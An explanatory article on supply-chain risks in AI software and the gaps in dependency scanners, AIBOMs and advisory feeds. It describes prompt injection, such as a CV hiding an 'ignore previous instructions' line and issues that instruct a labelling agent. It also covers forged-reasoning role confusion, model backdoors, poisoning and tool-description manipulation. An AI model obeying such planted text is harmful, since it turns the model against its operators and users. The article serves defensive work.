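# Supply-chain attacks on software that uses AI, and what dependency scanners miss

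## How AI widens the software supply chain

A software supply chain is everything made by others that goes into building or running a program, plus the route by which it arrives. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with one of those parts or with the route, and the program's own developers then introduce the harm themselves. Nearly all software is vulnerable to this because it reuses other people's code. Software that contains AI models, or that developers write with AI agents, is vulnerable in more places because it also takes in model files, training data and ordinary text that steers what a model does. Development teams commonly monitor their supply chain with a dependency scanner, which compares a program's third-party packages with records of known problems, but much of what AI adds is not a package.

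### Packages, registries and lockfiles

Developers mostly reuse code by installing packages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines a package as a versioned archive file that people download and install. The packages a program needs are its dependencies. Developers list them in a manifest, such as requirements.txt or pyproject.toml in Python, and a package manager such as pip fetches them from a registry, a server that holds packages. Python's default registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Any Python developer can publish on PyPI, so a stranger can upload a package under any name not already taken.

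Packages have dependencies of their own, called the program's transitive dependencies, and their number varies widely. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) describes a Java project that declares eight packages and ends up with 127. Across 50 popular Java projects, the average ratio of transitive to declared packages was 24.7; across 50 Python projects it was only 1.5. *PyPitfall* (2025), which covers 378,573 packages on PyPI, reports a far higher Python figure, with an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones. Much of the gap probably arises because *PyPitfall* counts a package each time it appears in the tree. As a rough estimate from Arafat's small Python sample, a program with 40 declared packages would install about 100, more than half of them from people the program's developers never picked.

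A manifest often permits a range of versions, so two installations a week apart can fetch different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, direct and transitive. It usually also records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Python had no standard lockfile until March 2025, when its community accepted the format that Cannon (2024) proposed in *PEP 751*. The format requires hashes for package archives, whereas developers have to opt in to them in the older requirements files, as Cannon points out. Hashes stop an attacker from swapping a file after the developers have locked it. They don't help if the package was already malicious when it was locked, because every later installation fetches the same malicious file and its hash matches.

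A supply-chain attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's systems. Suppose someone steals the password of a volunteer who maintains a small date-formatting package and publishes a new version with a few extra lines of code. Programs that accept new versions pick it up at their next build, many of them as a transitive dependency that nobody on the team has heard of. The extra lines run with the rights of whoever installed the package, and on a developer's laptop or a build server those rights often include access to passwords and access keys. The package has the right name, comes from the right registry, and is installed with the command the team runs every day. AI software is exposed to the same kind of attack. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance by national cyber agencies from New Zealand's NCSC (2026), mentions a 2024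 case in which users who installed a compromised AI library also got cryptocurrency-mining malware.

### What AI adds

AI first adds models to the supply chain. A model file holds weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Few teams train a large model from scratch. They download one from a model hub such as Hugging Face and may then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. A model can therefore depend on earlier models and datasets, much as a package has transitive dependencies. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traces the dependencies of ML-Mamba, a GitHub project that uses two models from Hugging Face. Their makers fine-tuned those models on two datasets, ultrachat_200k and ultrafeedback_binarized.

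The models and datasets behind an AI application are harder to trace than its software packages. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) mapped 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and found that 42.8% of the models relied on other models. The software libraries were easy to find because dependency files list them, but for models and data the researchers had to rely on what the makers chose to document. Of the applications, 2,008 named their models and 308 mentioned a dataset.

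Many applications also look up documents while they run. When a customer asks a question, the program finds a relevant help page or email, adds it to the model's input, and has the model answer from it. Nobody installs the document, it has no version number, and its owner can change it between requests.

Coding agents add another group of dependencies. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a project, edits files and runs commands. It works inside a program called the harness, which gives it tools and controls which commands need approval. Developers tell agents how to work on a project in a rules file. More than 60,000 open-source projects use one common format, AGENTS.md, and the sample file on its website starts with a command that installs dependencies. A line of prose in a rules file can therefore determine which software is installed on a machine.

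A skill is a shareable folder that extends what an agent can do. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires it to contain a file of instructions and allows it to contain scripts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the format as an open standard in December 2025. Skills also have supply chains. According to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), they depend on other skills, software packages and outside services, and package analysis does not cover all of these.

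Tool servers are programs that offer an agent tools, such as a database search, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A project names its servers in a configuration file. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, argue that a tool server is a dependency like any other, except that the application connects to it without a package manager. The developers' code determines which library function runs and when, but the model chooses which of a server's tools to use. The model chooses based on plain-language descriptions of the tools, and *MCP-Eco* (2026) notes that the wording of a description can change what an agent does. Of the 1,723 applications that Majeed and colleagues examined, only 37.2% required a person's approval before a tool call.

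Finally, agents now choose packages themselves, even when no one asks for one by name. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents and counted 53,277 changes to dependencies, 45% of them additions. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 sixty programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning a dependency. In 146 of the 180 runs, the agent declared the package the researchers had in mind. Until recently a person made that choice, and any suspicion they felt about an odd name or an unknown publisher was part of the defence.

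### How a document becomes a command

Text counts as a dependency here because of how language models take input. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Everything the model is meant to take into account has to go into that sequence, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents and tool output. Typically, the application fills in a template that has a slot for the document among the instructions. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes what reaches the model as "one flat token stream", and the model has to infer which parts of it carry authority.

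An attacker can exploit that inference. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruitment system that instructs a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Specialists call this kind *indirect* because the candidate never accessed the recruiter's system and only wrote something that the system would later read.

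Security engineers have seen a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program pastes them into its own query. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, as the newest failure of a channel that carries both control and data. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. There is no real dispute that SQL has a grammar by which a parser can tell a command from a value, and that natural language has no such grammar.

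Developers label the parts of a model's input with tags that mark a passage as coming from the system's operator, the user or a tool, but these labels are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then tagged text in the style of a model's private reasoning as a user's message, the probe still gave an average probability of 85% that it was the model's own reasoning. In a related experiment, attacks using forged reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after the researchers reworded the forgeries in a neutral style and kept the argument the same. The models identified the speaker by the style of the text, which an attacker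 controls. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products, but the explanation is still useful.

Whether the weakness is permanent depends on how future models are built. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way and does not enforce a separation between them. For *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), researchers trained two small models to handle the operator's instructions, the user's input and the model's output as separate streams. Without any security training, these models resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data. This is encouraging, but models of four and seven billion parameters are some way from a commercial coding agent. For now, it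 is safest to assume that any text that reaches a model may act as a command.

Data poisoning also relies on planted text, but the attacker places it in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An injected instruction works while the model is reading it and does not change the weights, so removing the document normally stops the attack. Agents that keep notes between sessions are an exception. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a retrieved document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Deleting a poisoned document after a model has trained on it does not repair that model, because the document's effect is already in the weights. The security organisation OWASP lists the two attacks separately in its top ten risks for language-model applications. *Shifting from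 Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection to the older injection weaknesses, and poisoning to failures to verify where data came from. The same web page can be used for either attack, depending on whether an application retrieves it or trains on it.

### An example application

A hypothetical company runs a customer-support service written in Python. The service's manifest declares 40 packages. One is a library that routes each request to one of several AI models, so it holds the access keys to the company's paid model accounts. One of the models is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights. The company got it from a hub and fine-tuned it on old support tickets and a collection of web pages. The developers work with a coding agent that has a rules file, two skills and one tool server. In the build system, where the company tests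 and packages its releases, a second agent reads and labels each new issue (a bug report or request filed with the project).

The parts of this application can do harm in different ways, and the way determines which checks might detect it. Code takes effect when a computer executes it, and an analyst can examine it beforehand. Text takes effect when a model reads it. It can look harmless to a program that scans for malicious code, and its effect depends on the model and the rest of the input. Learned behaviour is stored in the weights and appears only when the model runs, and nobody can identify it by reading the file. Some components take effect in more than one way, and some change from one kind to another. For example, a customer's message arrives as text and becomes learned behaviour if the company later adds it to the fine-tuning set.

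| Component | Who controls it | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 declared packages, including the model-routing library | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | Code |
| About 60 transitive packages | Maintainers whom other maintainers chose | Code |
| Open-weight model | Its publisher on the hub, and the makers of any model it builds on | Learned behaviour; in some file formats also code |
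| Tickets in the fine-tuning set | Customers wrote them; the company selected them | Learned behaviour, after training |
| Web pages in the fine-tuning set | The owners of the sites, and anyone who can edit the pages | Learned behaviour, after training |
| New customer messages | Customers, or anyone posing as one | Text |
| Coding agent and labelling agent | The suppliers of the harness and the model; the company sets permissions | Code and learned behaviour |
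| Rules file | The developers, and anyone whose changes they accept | Text |
| Two skills | Their authors | Text, and code if they include scripts |
| Tool server | Its publisher or operator | Code, and text in its tool descriptions and results |
| Issues that the labelling agent reads | Anyone who can open an issue | Text |

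## What a dependency scanner checks and why it misses AI attacks

A dependency scanner normally covers only the first two rows of the table above, the declared and transitive packages. It uses software composition analysis (SCA), which looks up packages in databases of known problems. SCA doesn't normally examine what the code does, so its results are only as good as the scanner's list of packages and those databases.

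### From lockfile to report

The scan starts with the project's manifests and lockfiles. Google's free scanner, OSV-Scanner, reads formats including uv.lock for Python and bun.lock for JavaScript, according to Google's *Open Source Security* blog. A lockfile is the better source because it includes the transitive packages, with exact versions.

If a project has only a manifest, the scanner has to resolve the transitive packages itself. For Java projects that use the Maven build tool, OSV-Scanner computes the full graph of direct and transitive packages, using versions and requirements from deps.dev, a Google service. Google's *Supported Languages and Lockfiles* lists support for private registries as still to come, so a company's internal packages may be missing from the graph. Library code that a developer copied into the project by hand is even harder to identify, because no manifest lists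 it. For C and C++ projects, OSV-Scanner estimates which version the copy came from.

Many tools save the resulting list as an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of a program's components, and run the lookup on that. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that looking up known vulnerabilities was the most discussed security use of SBOMs. The obstacles it lists include false positives and hidden packages.

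Next, the scanner gives each package a standard identifier. One common format is the package URL, which writes version 2.3.1 of a PyPI package called example as pkg:pypi/example@2.3.1. The identifier includes the registry because unrelated packages on PyPI and npm can share a name. Older vulnerability records use another scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which names a vendor and a product instead of a package. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) describes translation between the schemes as often ambiguous or incomplete. According to *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026), this translation is a well-documented cause of both false alarms and misses.

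The scanner then looks up each identifier in one or more advisory databases. An advisory is a published record that certain versions of a package are vulnerable or malicious. Many advisories carry a CVE number, which comes from a global catalogue of about 330,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and CPE names to the catalogue's entries. The GitHub Advisory Database and OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) organise their records by package, which suits a scanner better.

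An advisory usually gives a range of affected versions, such as "at least 1.2.0 and below 1.3.5", and the scanner checks whether the installed version falls inside it. Tools can give different results for test releases, such as 1.4.0-alpha.1, which comes before 1.4.0. Mandl and colleagues note that some tools count these releases as part of an affected range, while others ignore them unless the advisory names them.

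Some scanners add reachability analysis, which tests whether the program can ever run the vulnerable function. The scanner builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and follows the calls from the points where the program starts. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the team can usually postpone the upgrade. But the call graph is often incomplete. Google's *Project Source Scanning* states that the Rust version of the analysis has to compile the code first and doesn't support dynamically linked libraries or dependencies that link code in other languages. In an agent, the model chooses its tools as it runs, so a call graph built beforehand can show only that any of those tools might run.

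Reachability is also the wrong filter for malicious packages, because they often do harm before the program calls any of their code. npm runs a package's installation scripts automatically, as Guo, Liu and colleagues explain in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious Python packages, reports that 94.4% of the malicious packages in its analysis attacked during installation. A team that hides "unreachable" findings should still show malware.

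### A scan of the example application

Suppose the support service's lockfile lists about 100 packages, including quotetrim 2.3.1, an invented package that strips quoted replies from emails. Nobody at the company chose it, but the service's email library, one of the 40 declared packages, needs it. According to an advisory, quotetrim versions from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.3.4 let a sender overwrite files on the server by giving an attachment a specially crafted name.

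The scanner finds quotetrim in the lockfile, forms the identifier pkg:pypi/quotetrim@2.3.1, retrieves the advisory and confirms that 2.3.1 is in the affected range. The call graph contains a path from the function that handles incoming email, through the email library, to the flawed function, so the report lists a severe, reachable vulnerability and recommends version 2.3.4. SCA is very good at this because it follows the advisories for 100 packages, which no team could do by hand, and shows developers what is wrong, which declared package brought it in and how to fix it.

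The scanner's report lists the library that loads the open-weight model but not the model itself, because the service downloads the model with a line of code that names its location on the hub. Checking the model file for hidden code takes a separate tool, a model-file scanner. The report also omits the support tickets and web pages in the fine-tuning set, the customers' messages, and the issues in the project. Most of those messages and issues arrive after the scan.

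The scanner also misses the agents, because the service's manifest lists neither the coding agent on the developers' laptops nor the labelling agent in the build system. The rules file and the skills are in the project folder, but an ordinary scanner doesn't treat them as manifests. If a skill's script installs packages, the scanner doesn't list them either. The command that starts the tool server is in a configuration file that most package managers never read. After the team upgrades quotetrim, the report shows no problems, even though the scanner hasn't checked nine of the eleven rows in the table.

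### Unlisted, unmatched and late

A dependency scanner can miss an attack because the affected item isn't on the scanner's list, because no advisory matches the item, or because the scan result arrives after the harm is done.

The issues that the labelling agent reads are an example of unlisted items. An attacker opens an issue that contains instructions for the agent, and the agent follows them. An issue isn't a package, so no dependency scan would include it, however often the company ran one.

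An unmatched item is on the scanner's list, but the lookup finds no advisory for it. Suppose the company buys a scanner that lists models as well as packages, and someone has planted a backdoor in the model the company downloaded. The report now includes the model's name and revision but gives no warning, because nobody has discovered the backdoor and published an advisory.

Late results are common with hijacked packages. For example, a thief publishes a version of the model-routing library that steals access keys, and the company's build system installs it at 9 a.m. An advisory appears at 3 p.m., and that evening's scan correctly flags the package, hours after the keys were stolen. The compromise of LiteLLM, a real model-routing library, also led to a late result.

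The remedy depends on which of these applies. A fuller inventory, such as an AIBOM that includes models and datasets, helps only with unlisted items. To catch something that no advisory mentions, a team has to inspect the item itself. If results arrive late, the team can delay or block new versions before installation, or limit what an installed package can reach.

### How accurate the lookup is

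Mandl and colleagues tested the matching step in March 2026. They took 1,000 vulnerability records from OSV, 250 for each of four package ecosystems, and gave five tools the exact packages and versions listed in those records. Recall is the share of the 1,000 records that a tool reported. The last column gives the share of each tool's PyPI findings that were in the reference set.

| Tool | Recall, all four ecosystems | Recall, PyPI | PyPI findings in the reference set |
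|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 96% | 94% | 72% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 95% | 86% | 40% |
| OWASP Dependency-Track | 91% | 69% | 66% |
| Snyk | 90% | 95% | 67% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 61% | 78% | 53% |

The overall score can mislead a Python team. Dependency-Track found every Maven and npm record but missed almost a third of those for PyPI, while Snyk was the best of the five on PyPI but only fourth overall. The last column is harder to interpret because a finding outside the reference set may be a false alarm or a real vulnerability that OSV hadn't yet recorded. Using OSV as the reference probably also raises Trivy's score, since Trivy uses OSV as one of its own sources.

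This test didn't require the tools to find the packages, which they do less reliably. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared the output of SBOM tools with a verified list of components for Python software. One tool, gh-sbom, had 66.6% accuracy for package versions, and another, scancode, had 0% accuracy in detecting packages. If a package's version is missing, a scanner can't check whether it falls within a vulnerable range. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an older comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools run on the same application reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. The researchers advise against relying on a single scanner.

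A good scanner with a correct list of installed packages finds most known vulnerabilities in ordinary packages. Teams should check the list first. They can do this quickly by picking a few packages they know are installed, including some transitive ones, and seeing whether they appear in the report with the right versions.

### What advisories record about AI libraries

SCA helps AI security most by finding the many known flaws in AI libraries. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the GitHub Advisory Database for records from January 2025 to January 2026 that contain terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" or "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. After reading the packages' documentation, they judged that 84 of the packages exist mainly to run or coordinate language models. Those 84 accounted for 226 of the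 advisories. Another 16 packages, such as vector databases, have other uses but are often part of AI systems.

Advisories classify the programming error behind a vulnerability by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of such errors. Code injection was the most common error in the 295 advisories, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Deserialization rebuilds a program's data from a file or message, and it is unsafe if an attacker can craft the data to run code. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had a flaw of this type. Security engineers have dealt with all these errors for decades, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class specific to language models.

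A scanner handles a flaw in vLLM the same way it handled quotetrim, because the flaw has a package name, a range of affected versions and usually a fix. Of the 162 advisories for PyPI packages, 100 had a severity of high or critical, and 132 had a fix when the researchers collected the data. For the other 30, a scanner could warn the team but couldn't suggest a safe version.

To see what the advisories leave out, the researchers randomly sampled 100 advisories from the two groups of AI-related packages. Two researchers independently labelled each one with the risks in OWASP's top ten for language-model applications. The most common label was supply chain, which applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, meaning a model has more permissions or autonomy than is safe, applied to 20, prompt injection to 18, and data or model poisoning to 7.

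Several risks often formed a chain, and 37 of the advisories had more than one label. Seven combined prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling. In such a case, an attacker's text steers the model, the application fails to check the model's output, and that output reaches a component that can run commands.

GitHub's advisory format has no field for any of this. Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text processing. Its advisory correctly lists the CWE number for code injection, but nothing in the structured record indicates that the attack goes through a prompt template and text generated by a model. A team therefore can't sort its scan results by whether an outsider's text could trigger the flaw, which may be the most important thing to know for a service that reads strangers' emails.

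The percentages describe disclosed flaws in packages, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. OWASP's supply-chain category is broad enough to include an ordinary bug in a third-party AI library, so attackers had not necessarily tampered with the 44 of the 100 in that category. Because the database is organised by package, the sample would rarely have included a poisoned dataset or a malicious skill, which is partly why the researchers found no new weakness classes.

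### Vulnerability databases and malware feeds

Most advisories describe accidental flaws. Malicious packages need separate records because, as GitHub explains, registries typically take malware down and it isn't eligible for the usual process that assigns CVE numbers. A malicious-package feed is a stream of these records, each identifying a package, and usually the versions, that somebody has found to be malicious. The scanner matches them as it does other advisories, but people produce them differently and much faster.

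Dependabot, GitHub's built-in dependency scanner, sends alerts about a vulnerability advisory only after GitHub's staff have reviewed it, checking the package name, version range and severity. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 288,604 advisories in the database in August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 8.2%. Many of the others concern software outside the registries that GitHub covers, so the reviewed share is higher among advisories for software in those registries.

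For advisories published after June 2022, Segal and colleagues measured the time from the release of a fixed version to GitHub's review. The median was 2 days if the project's maintainers had filed the advisory on GitHub and 28 days if it came through the NVD. A tenth of all reviewed advisories took longer than 266 days. During this time, an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw, while users of the package get no alert.

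The workload has since grown sharply. GitHub published 4,101 reviewed advisories in all of 2025, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, and 1,560 in May 2026 alone. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*, also from GitHub, reports that even this wasn't enough to keep up. Delays in late 2026 may therefore be longer than those Segal and colleagues measured.

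The review also comes at the end of a long wait. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) puts the median time from the release of a vulnerable npm version to the publication of the vulnerability at about 71 months. An alert that late is often still useful for an accidental flaw, which can go unnoticed for years without hurting anyone, but a malicious package may steal a password within seconds of installation.

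GitHub publishes malware advisories automatically, without anyone reading them first. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* argues that a review queue measured in days would help attackers. Many of the records come from a public collection that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, started in 2023 with more than 15,000 reports. Volunteers and automated detectors add to it daily.

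Faster reporting is less accurate, and some reports turn out to be wrong. The collection has a folder for withdrawn advisories. An attacker could also try to use the feed itself as a means of attack by planting a false report against a popular package. GitHub's engineers therefore limit how many advisories a single import may create. An import that exceeds the limit stops completely and alerts the staff, who can trace every record to its origin and undo a bad batch in one step.

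GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced malware alerts in March 2026 for JavaScript packages only. Alerts for Python packages on PyPI, and for other registries, followed in July with GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026). The alerts are opt-in, so a company that has used Dependabot for years may still not receive them. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* (2022) describes an earlier attempt that failed because it sent alerts about private packages that merely had the same name as malicious packages on npm. GitHub's *Dependabot malware alerts* still warns of such false matches.

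Automatic publication shortens only the last step, because somebody first has to discover the malware, which can take years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. The detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious PyPI packages that neither OSV nor the commercial scanner Snyk had listed. PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed all of them. The packages had 39,420 downloads in three months, although some probably came from automated copies of the registry.

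People usually notice sooner when an attacker hijacks a popular package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 such attacks, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions. The registries no longer serve any of those versions, which protects everyone who installs the package later, whether or not they use a scanner. The advisory comes too late to prevent theft from people who had already installed a malicious version, but they learn from it that they should replace their passwords and keys.

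A detector that inspects a package's contents can flag a malicious package before anyone publishes an advisory. Guo and colleagues tested 11 such tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. GuardDog, which traces how data moves through the code, was the best tool that doesn't use a language model. It scored 93% on a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. IntelGuard, which uses a language model to compare the code with reports of earlier attacks, scored 96%. Among the other tools, recall ranged from 44% to 99% and precision from 50% to almost 100%.

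The main difficulty is that harmless and malicious packages use the same functions. A function that runs system commands can start a routine build step or give an attacker control of the machine, and the call looks the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues found that tools that analyse only code can't detect 21% of the malware, because the attack is in another part of the package. Such tools could also miss attacks in skills, where the harmful part may be a sentence of instructions.

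### Whether scanning can be extended to AI components

Companies that sell scanners say scanning can be extended to cover the new risks by adding malware feeds and including AI components in the list of what is checked. Anchore's *Black October 2026* acknowledges that vulnerability scanning misses components that are absent from dependency manifests, and presents SBOMs as the answer. Anchore has also extended its product to AI models. Endor Labs' *Threat Center and Package Firewall for VS Code Extensions* introduces malware protection for code editor extensions, and the company also sells products for governing AI models, tool servers and skills.

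Dependency scanning can work well for AI components that have a stable name and fixed contents. Many tool servers are ordinary npm or PyPI packages, so once someone reports a malicious one, an advisory feed can list it and a scanner can match it. Advisories could also list the hashes of known malicious models, so that scanners could check model files in a similar way. Even without advisories, a software bill of materials (SBOM) that lists the models and tool servers in use would show a company what to investigate when it hears of an attack. However, an SBOM can be incomplete. Many popular container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, contain manually installed software that common SBOM generators overlook, according to *Software Dark Matter*.

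Critics object that text and model weights have no vulnerable version to match. Shifat and colleagues argue that mechanisms such as dynamic prompts and autonomous tool use "do not map cleanly to conventional package-level risk". An advisory has to identify a faulty version and, ideally, a corrected one, but a customer's message has no version. Prompt injection affects current models in general, so an advisory about it would have to mark every version as affected and none as fixed. Developers would soon learn to ignore an alert they could never clear.

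The objection is strongest for text that arrives while the program is running, and longer lists and faster feeds don't answer it. It is weaker for weights, since a downloaded model has a revision and a hash. But the company in the example fine-tuned its model, which changed the weights and therefore the hash. An advisory for the original file would no longer match the company's copy, even though a backdoor might have survived the fine-tuning. A scanner could still link the copy to the advisory if the company had recorded which model it started from.

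Tool servers can also change without a new version. If the publisher runs the server on its own machines, it can rewrite a tool's description at any time, and the company's configuration file stays the same. Anyone assessing a scanner that advertises AI coverage should ask how it checks the listed models, skills and tool servers. If it only compares them with reports of known malicious items, it will miss new attacks. If it also inspects their contents, the buyer needs its error rates for that type of content, because a scanner that is accurate on npm packages may not be accurate on a page of instructions.

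## Listing the models, data and agent files an application depends on

To list the parts of the support service that aren't packages, the company needs an AIBOM, which is an SBOM extended to models, datasets and other AI components. Few of these components have advisories to match against, so the list is mainly useful for checking whether the company uses a model or tool server that someone has reported as compromised.

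### Finding the components

No single manifest lists all of an application's AI components, so the company has to look in several places. To find the models, developers can search the code and configuration for lines that download from a hub. They should then compare the results with the weight files on their servers and in their container images, because a model that someone copied by hand won't appear in that search.

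Monitoring a program as it runs can reveal models that it selects only at runtime. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that intercepts the loading of libraries and models during an analysis job and records a checksum of each model file. The researchers tested it on a cancer-prediction model in a simulated research environment, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

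The support service's routing library also sends requests to models on suppliers' servers. The company never receives those models' weights, so it can't hash them. It can record the supplier, the date and the most specific model version the supplier offers, since a general model name may later refer to a different model.

Rules files and skills are usually in the project folder, but developers also keep some in their personal settings, where they affect every project on the developer's laptop and aren't in any repository. The harness's configuration files list the tool servers. The labelling agent's prompt and permissions are in the build system's configuration.

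Since nobody can list customer messages or issues in advance, the company can instead list the channels they arrive through, noting who can write to each one and which model reads it. For example, the entry "issues: anyone can write; the labelling agent reads" shows where a stranger's text reaches an agent.

### What CycloneDX and SPDX record

Most SBOM tools write one of two formats, CycloneDX from OWASP or SPDX from the Linux Foundation. Both were first made for ordinary software and later added fields for AI. Many of the fields CycloneDX added hold the contents of a model card, the document in which a publisher describes a model's purpose, training data and limitations.

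| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| First version with AI fields | 1.5, June 2023 | 3.0, April 2024 |
| Models | A component with model-card fields | AI profile with 20 fields, 5 of them required |
| Datasets | A component of type "data", with hashes and links | Dataset profile with 18 fields, 6 of them required |
| Often preferred for | Vulnerability management and build automation | Licence compliance and tracing origins |

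*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the CycloneDX date. Most of the SPDX details come from *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the group that wrote the two profiles. The AI profile has fields for a model's origin, architecture, training and known risks. The Dataset profile covers how the data was collected, what it is for, and whether it contains sensitive information.

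The group considered 103 fields and required only those that real projects were most likely to be able to fill in. This makes the format easier to adopt, but a valid SPDX file can omit much of what a security team wants to know.

CycloneDX is weaker at describing how datasets relate to each other. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues point out in *TAIBOM* (2025) that it can't express which data trained a model and which tested it. They also criticise SPDX for treating datasets as generic files, but SPDX 3.0 has a separate profile for datasets. Both formats can hold the hashes, licences and origins the support service needs, so the better choice is whichever one the company's scanner already reads.

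### Rules files, skills, prompts and tool servers

AIBOMs still have no agreed way to list agent files. A company can list a rules file as a generic file with a hash, or a tool server as an ordinary package, but another company's tool may record them differently. A buyer searching its suppliers' AIBOMs for a malicious skill could then miss it.

Chu's Agent Bill of Materials, one of several extensions researchers have proposed, adds system prompts, the initial contents of an agent's memory, and tool servers. The sample entry for a file-management server includes the server's version, its hash and the folders it may read or write. No standards body has adopted the proposal, and Chu presents no tool that produces such a list.

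*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a list of skills, compatible with CycloneDX 1.6, that existing tools such as Dependency-Track could read. Each entry includes the skill's hash, its dependencies and the permissions it declares, but a malicious author can declare fewer permissions than the skill's scripts use.

For tool servers, a version and a hash are not enough. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a reviewer also needs to know what the server presents to the agent, including its tool names and descriptions, the inputs each tool accepts, and any approval step before a tool runs. A company can already do part of this by saving and hashing the descriptions a server returns, then comparing the hash at each new connection. Most changes will be harmless, so when the hash differs, a person has to read the new descriptions to judge whether they are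 safe.

### An entry for the support service's model

Suppose the company downloaded a model called assist-7b from an invented publisher, Northlake, and fine-tuned it. The fine-tuned model's entry could look like the table below, where the last column shows how the company knows each fact.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | support-assist, build of 3 November 2026 | Company's own record |
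| File hashes | SHA-256 hash of each weight file | Company computed them |
| Base model | northlake/assist-7b, with the full identifier of the revision | Company's download record |
| Base model's file hashes | SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file | Company computed them |
| Model behind the base model | northlake/core-7b, revision unknown | Northlake's model card |
| Fine-tuning data | Snapshots of support tickets and web pages, with hashes | Company's own record |
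| Base model's training data | "Public web text", no dataset named | Northlake's model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the base model; terms for some web pages unknown | Licence file and company's review |
| Used by | Customer-support service | Company's own record |

Because fine-tuning changed the model's hash, the company relies on the base-model rows to connect a report about assist-7b to its own copy. A report about core-7b would be harder to resolve because the company would know the model is related but not whether Northlake used the affected revision. It would have to ask Northlake or assume that Northlake did.

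The web-page snapshot needs a record of each page's address and collection date, as well as a single hash. Suppose the owner of a help site announces that an intruder edited its pages between 5 and 12 October. The company needs the addresses and dates to find out whether its fine-tuning data includes the altered text. It can use the hash only to confirm that the snapshot hasn't changed since the company made it.

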